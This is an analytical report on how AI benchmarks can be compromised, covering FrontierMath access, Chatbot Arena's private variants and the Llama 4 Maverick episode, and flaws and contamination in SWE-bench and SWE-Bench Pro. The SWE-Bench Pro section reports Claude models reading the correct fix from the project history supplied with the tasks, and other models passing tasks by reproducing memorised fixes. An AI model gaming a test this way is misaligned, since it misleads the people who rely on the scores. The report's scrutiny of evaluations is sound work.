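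Tier 4 allows a more direct test because Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of some problems from OpenAI. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs, including five that were held out.

The held-out problems make up 20 of the 48, so if access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, about 3.3 of the eight solved problems (8 × 20/48) should be held-out ones. The actual number was five, so GPT-5 Pro did a little better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Luck alone would produce five or more about 18% of the time. These results show no sign that access helped, though eight problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

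Epoch AI has since published the same comparison for two later models, in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and problems | Solved, among problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Solved, among held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
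| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no evidence that OpenAI had fitted the model to the problems it could see. That is correct, but a gap as wide as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur only about 3% of the time if the two groups of problems were equally hard for the model. Seeing a problem is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the held-out problems were probably easier.

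An easier held-out group weakens this test, because it could hide a real advantage on the other problems. Suppose a model without any help would solve 10% of the 28 other problems and 50% of the 20 held-out ones. If a leak raised the first figure to 18%, the model would still do better on the held-out problems, and the table would look reassuring. Giving both groups to a rival's model, which has had access to neither, would show whether the gap is the same, but Epoch AI's three posts give the split only for OpenAI's models. The Tier 4 rows also can't count as three independent tests, because the models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that earlier models had solved.

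On Tiers 1 to 3 the gap goes the other way, which is what a leak would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the 53 held-out problems. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, a rough calculation suggests the model's true score on them could be from 5 points higher to 25 points lower than on the rest. OpenAI also has the statements of those 53 problems, so they are a weaker control than the held-out problems in Tier 4.

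When Epoch AI tests OpenAI's model, it sends the model even the held-out questions, though not the answers. Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers "for data security", which was possible because the model's weights are open. It can't do the same with a model that only OpenAI and its partners can run.

The overall evidence is against a large leak, and I would not expect a better-designed comparison to find one.

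### The corrected benchmark and the scores of 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that its ongoing AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, and that it believed most of the flags were right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried the notice while people checked the results. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43.

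Every score above, including both of o3's and everything in the table, comes from the uncorrected version. Errors in the answer key usually lower scores, because models lose credit for correct answers. They could also distort the comparison between seen and held-out problems. If more of the faulty Tier 4 problems were among the 28 that OpenAI could see, its models would have looked worse on those 28 for reasons unrelated to access.

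The errors could also help show whether a model had learned the old answer key, since a model that worked the problems out would usually not give the same wrong answers. Epoch AI did not report in its list of changes how often OpenAI's models had given those answers.

Scores on the corrected Tier 4 rose quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI ran both models in its standard harness. OpenAI owned the benchmark and could see part of it, but this did not keep it ahead of Anthropic.

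By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's most recent models scored slightly higher on Tier 4 than Claude Fable, which had reached roughly 90% by the summer, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. OpenAI's access to the benchmark could explain a lead that small, but it can't explain much of their score, because Anthropic's model came close without any access.

How much OpenAI can see is less clear now than when GPT-5.4 came out. Epoch AI reported then that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI had kept its promise to hold back about 50 solutions, and it had also held back 20 Tier 4 problems entirely. The June correction has since changed or removed many of these problems. On the page for the corrected version, Epoch AI writes that OpenAI "has exclusive access to a subset of the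 benchmark" and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details. This is much better than the December 2024 footnote, since anyone who looks up a score now sees who paid for the test.

### Other companies and later terms

Epoch AI has tried several ways of dividing the work of testing with developers. For OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI ran the model 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers. Google's 2026 paper *AI co-mathematician* describes a stricter arrangement for the system of that name. Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record at the time. *AI co-mathematician* also notes that Google set no limit on computing and used its own tools, which Epoch AI's usual tests don't allow. Epoch AI controlled the questions and the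 grading, but Google controlled the harness and the computing, so the score isn't directly comparable with those from Epoch AI's standard harness.

Another developer, xAI, paid Epoch AI to test its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, with eight of the 48 problems lost to technical errors. Together with the 10% for o3, this is fair evidence that Epoch AI publishes results unfavorable to its paying clients. It still relies on those clients for money and for early access to models such as GPT-5.4, which it tested before release.

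Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. Developers still help pay for the test by buying access to the programs that check proposed solutions, but Epoch AI commits on its *FrontierMath* page for these problems to grant that access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". Sponsors also cannot see the solutions in advance, because none are known. GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved half of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, solved none of the problems in the newer benchmark.

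## Chatbot Arena and the companies that host leaderboards

OpenAI could read most of the FrontierMath problems before its models were tested on them. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, has no fixed set of questions to buy or leak, because visitors write their own. Developers can still influence the ranking by choosing which versions of their models to enter and which scores to make public.

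Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started collecting votes on AI models' answers in April 2023. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast around 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. The number of votes later passed 3 million. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. However, the votes measure preference, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

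### From votes to a rating

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that looks for the set of ratings that best fits all the wins and losses at once. If model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A gets a higher rating than C even if the two have never met. The gap between two ratings converts into an expected win rate:

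win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A has a rating of 1200 and B has 1100, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56 of the time, or 64%. *GenAI Arena* (2024), a paper on a similar voting site, works through the same case. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A gap of 10 points gives the higher-rated model a win rate of only 51.4%.

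### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the site. The researchers combined several sources covering 2 million battles (Arena's word for a comparison between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers. Because the public data leave out tests of unreleased models, they also ran a script from January to March 2025 that started 5,864 battles on the site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

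LMArena, as the team running the site called itself at the time, let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under codenames and then publish the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 of these private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that can read images. The counts for the main leaderboard, and the highest share of a day's battles that any one model from each developer took part in, were as follows:

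| Developer | Private variants identified | Highest daily share of battles for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16.2% |
| Allen AI (a nonprofit laboratory) | 0 | 3.4% |

These figures are approximate. A model's answer about who made it can be wrong, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues could not identify another 14 private models. The daily shares come from samples of 100 to 200 battles. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it was.

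Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the outcome. Many of them, including the two lead authors, worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute the count of Meta's variants.

LMArena disputed the claim that private testing was an unstated policy. It pointed to rules it had published in March 2024, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* did mention "preview testing" with developers. Yet in the same reply LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. LMArena also said that any developer could use private testing and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. According to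 Singh and colleagues, Cohere had tested none before it began submitting variants for their study. They found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once.

### What publishing only the best score adds

Ratings contain random error because they come from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, for a model facing opponents about as good as itself. That is about 10 points with 1,200 votes and about 6 with 3,000.

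Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants whose true rating is 1200, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring variant will score about 1215. If the developer publishes only that score, its model appears to be 15 points better than it is. Against an equally good model with an accurate rating of 1200, the rating formula predicts a win rate of 52%, when the true figure is 50%.

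A rating difference too small for users to notice can change a model's place on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names, and Arena rated them 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the two scores had overlapping error ranges, so the gap was within normal statistical noise. This is correct, but a developer that can keep the lower score private and publish only the higher one still benefits from the noise.

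The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants. With 27 equally good variants and the same error, it would be about 20 points, which predicts a win rate of 53%. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 18 points for that case, and the exact average for the size of error they use is about 14. The two sides therefore don't disagree much about luck alone.

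LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree about how much testing several variants raises a company's top score when the variants really differ. The paper gives two inconsistent estimates from simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box and about 50 points for twenty in the main text. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ, and that they chose this number arbitrarily. The objection is fair, since nobody outside the companies knows how much, say, Meta's 27 variants differed in strength. But they are unlikely to have been equally strong. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release, Arena rated them 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

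If the ten variants' true ratings also vary by about 10 points, the best score will be about 22 points above the average variant. On average, half of that will be a real advantage with Arena's voters and half will be luck. LMArena considers the real advantage a benefit, since a good benchmark "should help people find the best model". That's a reasonable argument for private testing, but not for keeping the number of variants a developer tried secret from the public.

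Votes cast after the developer has made its choice can remove the luck, because they played no part in that choice. In the first example, if Arena counted the old and new votes together, 1,200 new votes would cut the 15-point gain to about 8, and a total of 3,600 new votes would cut it to about 4.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised its Maverick model with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", in launch text that the blogger Simon Willison reproduces in *llama 4*. (Arena borrowed the Elo scale from chess.) That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Maverick model that people could download was different from this version.

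LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that the answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. According to the newsletter AiNews, LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which scored below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

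Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation and that it often tries out several variants. It had also included "Experimental" in the model's name. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, but that Meta did not tell readers the score didn't apply to the model they could download. OpenAI had done something similar four months earlier, when it announced a FrontierMath score for a version of o3 it never sold.

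Maverick's fall was probably too large to be due to luck. If Meta had picked the luckiest of 27 equally good variants, the public version should have scored perhaps 20 points lower, which would not normally put a second-placed model behind several older ones. Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so more votes would not have corrected its score, and the remedy was to test the model Meta had released.

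### What developers learn from the votes

Developers also collect data from Arena. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every question that Arena sends to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can ask LMArena for 20% of the data involving its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

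LMArena objected that the study put open models' share at 8.8%, when LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The published version of the study gives 8.9% for strictly open-source models, which excludes open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Private testing is one reason for the unequal shares, because every extra variant receives its own questions. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. Another reason is that LMArena shows some models more often than others. It says it favors the best models, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience. It also retires older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although LMArena's code officially listed 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight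 ones.

Retiring a model can also distort the ratings of those that remain. Visitors' questions change over time. For example, the share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions, and the Bradley-Terry method still uses its past battles to rate the others. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through while the mix of tasks was changing put all four in the wrong order.

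To find out whether Arena data helps a developer climb the leaderboard, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model. They trained each version the same amount but took 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that Google featured in its Gemini launch.

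| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, the figure Singh and colleagues give in their abstract. MMLU scores fell slightly, so the training did not improve the model in general. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result is not reliable evidence about Arena itself. Singh and colleagues reply that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but training a model to please one kind of judge could weaken that correlation. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data teaches a model what Arena's users ask and like, but weaker evidence of how many rating points a developer would gain.

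Most of the gain came with the first 30%, which suggests that a developer with a moderate amount of data could get much of the benefit. LMArena has published more than 100,000 conversations that anyone can use. Recent data may be more useful, though, because visitors repeat questions. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues think it likely that developers use their Arena data to gain an advantage, but they don't show that OpenAI or Google did so.

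### Arena's new rules

LMArena, now called Arena, has since rewritten its policy. Under the April 2026 version, all developers may test multiple variants before release, within the limits of Arena's system. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had promised this label only for models from developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel, and had set the number of fresh votes at 2,000. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed.

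Other changes deal with the Maverick problem. A model must be publicly available to be on the leaderboard. If a developer wants a score shortly before release, it has to confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs from the tested one. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

Arena did not adopt its critics' two main proposals: publishing the score of every private variant and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model from testing, and Arena still sends the results only to the developer, with conversation data to help improve its models. Fresh votes should remove most of the luck from the published score, but the developer keeps the extra data and can still choose the variant that voters like best. Readers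 can't see how many others it tried.

Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard using its published code and data. People can check the calculation that turns votes into ratings, but Singh and colleagues found that the public data left out private battles, which is why they needed the script.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Another company, Hugging Face, hosted much of the public record of Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues reconstructed more than a year of the leaderboard's history from 14,300 entries that LMArena had published there. Hugging Face has also run its own leaderboard for open models, and it could become one of Anthropic's outside evaluators.

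In September 2026, Nvidia announced it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia makes chips but also develops models, and it says that it has released more than 500 of them on Hugging Face and is the platform's largest contributor of open models and data. Singh and colleagues also found two private variants of Nvidia models on Arena. The purchase would give a developer control of a site where people find, compare and test its competitors' models.

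Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. An S&P Global analyst said in Axios's *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that Hugging Face probably needed a richer owner to grow.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer and nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Axios asks whether Nvidia will nonetheless steer developers towards its own products. Huang also said Nvidia could help Hugging Face improve model evaluation, among other things. His promises cover the choice of models, software, cloud services and chips, but not who will decide how Hugging Face tests or ranks models.

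## SWE-bench, a coding benchmark that OpenAI corrected and then abandoned

Nobody controls SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the way Arena controls the rules of its own website. Researchers at Princeton University published it in 2023, and anyone can download the tasks and run a model on them. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, it got little attention until the company Cognition released its coding agent Devin, and then became the industry standard. OpenAI, whose own models are scored on it, later selected the tasks on which most developers reported results, and then urged them to stop reporting those results.

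### How unit tests grade a repair

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

Unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should, then grade the result. Some come with the original fix and fail on the old code but pass on the repaired code. Others pass both before and after the fix and show whether the model has broken something else. The model never sees the tests, and it solves the task only if its code passes all of them.

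This makes grading easy and repeatable, but the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a library for machine learning. A user had reported that the library ignored a setting called "copy". The user's report didn't mention a warning, but to pass the tests, a model had to add one saying that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the programmers had settled on while discussing their fix.

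### How OpenAI chose 500 tasks

OpenAI used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, to help judge how well its models could work without supervision. A benchmark that marks correct repairs as wrong makes a model look safer and less useful to customers than it is, so OpenAI had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to correct SWE-bench.

OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three checking each task. It dropped every task in which even one reviewer saw a serious fault, such as a vague description or an unfair test. That removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which it chose 500, keeping as many of the longest ones as it could. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators, published all the reviewers' notes and released the set in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

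OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, and fewer than 10% of its tasks would take a developer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as you would expect if the reviewers had mainly removed impossible ones. The correction could also help other companies' models. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

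### The audit of February 2026

Eighteen months later, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the engineers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

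In 49 of the 82 tasks, a repair could pass only if it matched details that the description left out. One task asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", so a model that wrote a correct function under another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description didn't ask for. One of these came from a fix for three problems in a mathematics library, but the task described only one of them. The remaining seven had other faults.

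The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without cheating, the highest honest score would have been 83.6%, less than three points above the best models' scores at the time.

The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, and tests that fail correct repairs are one reason a good model has trouble, so such tests should be more common in this sample than elsewhere. The audit also doesn't show that the other 362 tasks are sound. o3 may have passed some by guessing the name that the tests required. Others may have tests so loose that a bad repair passes, which would have kept those tasks out of the sample.

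Passing the tests also doesn't always mean a repair is good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed repairs that had passed and would have rejected about half. Maintainers can reject working code because it is badly written, so half the passes weren't necessarily wrong, but a score of 80% overstates how many of the repairs a project could use.

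OpenAI's choice of sample also limits how the results can be used. Deleting the 82 tasks would have removed the faulty ones that o3 couldn't pass but kept any faulty ones that it could pass. A model from Google or Anthropic might have failed different tasks.

### What the models remembered

OpenAI first found signs of contamination in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

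This led to the wider check in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes from memory. GPT-5 questioned the models. It was given the original fix and had 15 turns to get a model to reproduce it, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published examples but didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so readers can't work out how much memorization had raised the scores.

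Faulty tests make this contamination worse, because a model passes the pylint task if it has memorized the name "get_annotation" and probably fails if it writes its own solution. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement, stopped reporting them and asked other developers to do the same.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the figures support. Leading models solved about 400 of the 500 tasks. If 31 of those 400 were faulty, as with GPT-5.2, a model would have solved 369 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI reported no fault, leaving 49 unsolved. The reviewers had cleared 56 of the tasks that were difficult for o3. A gain of five points could therefore still have been real progress, although a gain of 0.1 points meant nothing.

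### Replies from the benchmark's authors and Epoch AI

SWE-bench's creators put the score at which the benchmark would be saturated at 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. One of them, Ofir Press, commented on OpenAI's audit in April 2026 in *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He wrote that the benchmark was now saturated at 93.9%, a score reported for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but that developers with lower scores still had room to improve.

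Other commenters asked how Mythos could score 93.9% if so many tasks were nearly impossible. Mythos failed about 30 tasks, so even if all its failures were among OpenAI's 82, it solved more than 50 of them. It may have memorized the fixes, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. One commenter on Hacker News suggested that Anthropic's models are good at predicting what names a project would use. That skill is useful, but SWE-bench isn't supposed to measure it. Another commenter argued that the scores are still meaningful, citing Anthropic's report on Mythos, which discusses contamination at length.

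In June, Press (2026) rejected the argument that public source material makes a benchmark invalid. Models score close to 0% when such a benchmark is new, he wrote, so they can't simply be reciting answers. This is a good answer to the claim that SWE-bench never measured anything, but a weaker defence of scores from 2026, when newer models had been trained on web data that included extensive discussion of the tasks. Also in June, the SWE-bench website still described the set's tasks as solvable and their tests as correct.

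Epoch AI, which also runs this benchmark, has marked it "Flawed". Below that label, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an older estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, a rate Epoch AI once called "relatively low". That would be 25 to 50 tasks, well below the 82 that OpenAI later found.

Epoch AI also records that developers did not always run all 500 tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Leaving tasks out is fairly common because some don't run reliably on every system. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23. The effect is probably small. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this would change one model's score by 0.1 points.

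### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and then dropped

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta holds a large stake. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, according to *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026). The tasks are longer than the old ones and cover several programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models, it found far less contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Latent Space noted that even Google's Gemini 3 scored higher than OpenAI's models, so OpenAI was not recommending a test that flattered it.

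The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results on 8 July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI had AI agents examine these, with a researcher reviewing the agents' findings, and also had five software engineers examine each one.

| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 |
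|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This is a better estimate for a whole benchmark than the February audit could give, because the filter covered every public task and checked for tests that were too loose as well as too strict. But engineers never reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true share could be higher.

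Models can solve some of these "broken" tasks too. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, and the engineers considered only 482 to be sound, so it solved at least 105 of the others. Loose tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), explain some of these passes. Some models had also found the answers. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reported in May that the files supplied with each SWE-Bench Pro task included the project's full history, and with it the correct fix. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve caught Claude models reading the fix.

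Datacurve stood to gain from its finding, as OpenAI did from its own. In June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the change raised Codex's overall score from 65 to 76, past Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI retracted its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro a few weeks later, in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing suited OpenAI, but Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for its own reasons, and the tasks are public, so anyone can check the faults.

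### Who decides that a benchmark is valid

No organisation is responsible for certifying benchmarks. In practice, a test matters as long as the leading developers include it in their launch announcements. Latent Space called OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified an "authoritative move that only OpenAI could have made".

OpenAI had advantages in finding the faults. It could afford to run o3 64 times on the tasks and pay engineers to study the failures. It could also read GPT-5.2's full reasoning, which its customers can't. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, told Latent Space that errors are much easier to find when you can compare a test with a very capable model's best attempt. That helps explain why three reviewers per task missed 82 faulty tasks in 2024. But Datacurve, which isn't a leading developer, found the exposed answers in SWE-Bench Pro, so outsiders with enough money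 for the runs can do much of this work.

Developers decide when to audit a benchmark. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified after scores had levelled off, and it chose which tasks to check based on o3's failures. A company has much less reason to pay for an audit of a benchmark where its own model has just set a record. I think OpenAI's findings are sound, because the examples are specific and easy to check, but they don't show which other popular benchmarks would fail the same inspection.

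OpenAI also cannot end a test on its own. Anthropic's scores of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.9% for Mythos were circulating two months after OpenAI asked developers to stop reporting SWE-bench scores.

In July, OpenAI named no successor to SWE-Bench Pro but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In February, it had cited its own GDPval as an example. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the answers. Artificial Analysis has kept changing its independent ranking. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that it replaced DeepSWE in October with FrontierCode, which grades code changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. The November version also includes Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks, and a test of questions about existing code.

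Developers also supply parts of these tests. Cognition, which sells Devin, wrote FrontierCode. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades the answers against a list of criteria, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviews suspected cheating. FrontierCode's 132 tasks are private, which makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from checking them for the kind of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

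## ARC-AGI, where the developer's software changes the score

FrontierCode's private tasks come from a company that sells a coding agent. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, also keeps most of its test questions private, but it doesn't sell a model. It writes the questions, runs the tests and publishes the results, so developers have less influence over scores on its ARC-AGI tests than on most benchmarks. But developers still supply the software that manages what a model remembers during a test. In September 2026, that software raised one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

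### Puzzles, games and hidden questions

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task on average, and about five minutes on a harder second version released in March 2025. Chollet and Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 to run prize competitions and test leading models.

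The third version, released in March 2026 and described in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a handful of controls and isn't told how to play or what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold.

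There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games form a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and the other half are for the foundation's competition. The semi-private set is less secure because the foundation has to send the games to the developers' computers. The foundation requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but accepts that some may leak over time.

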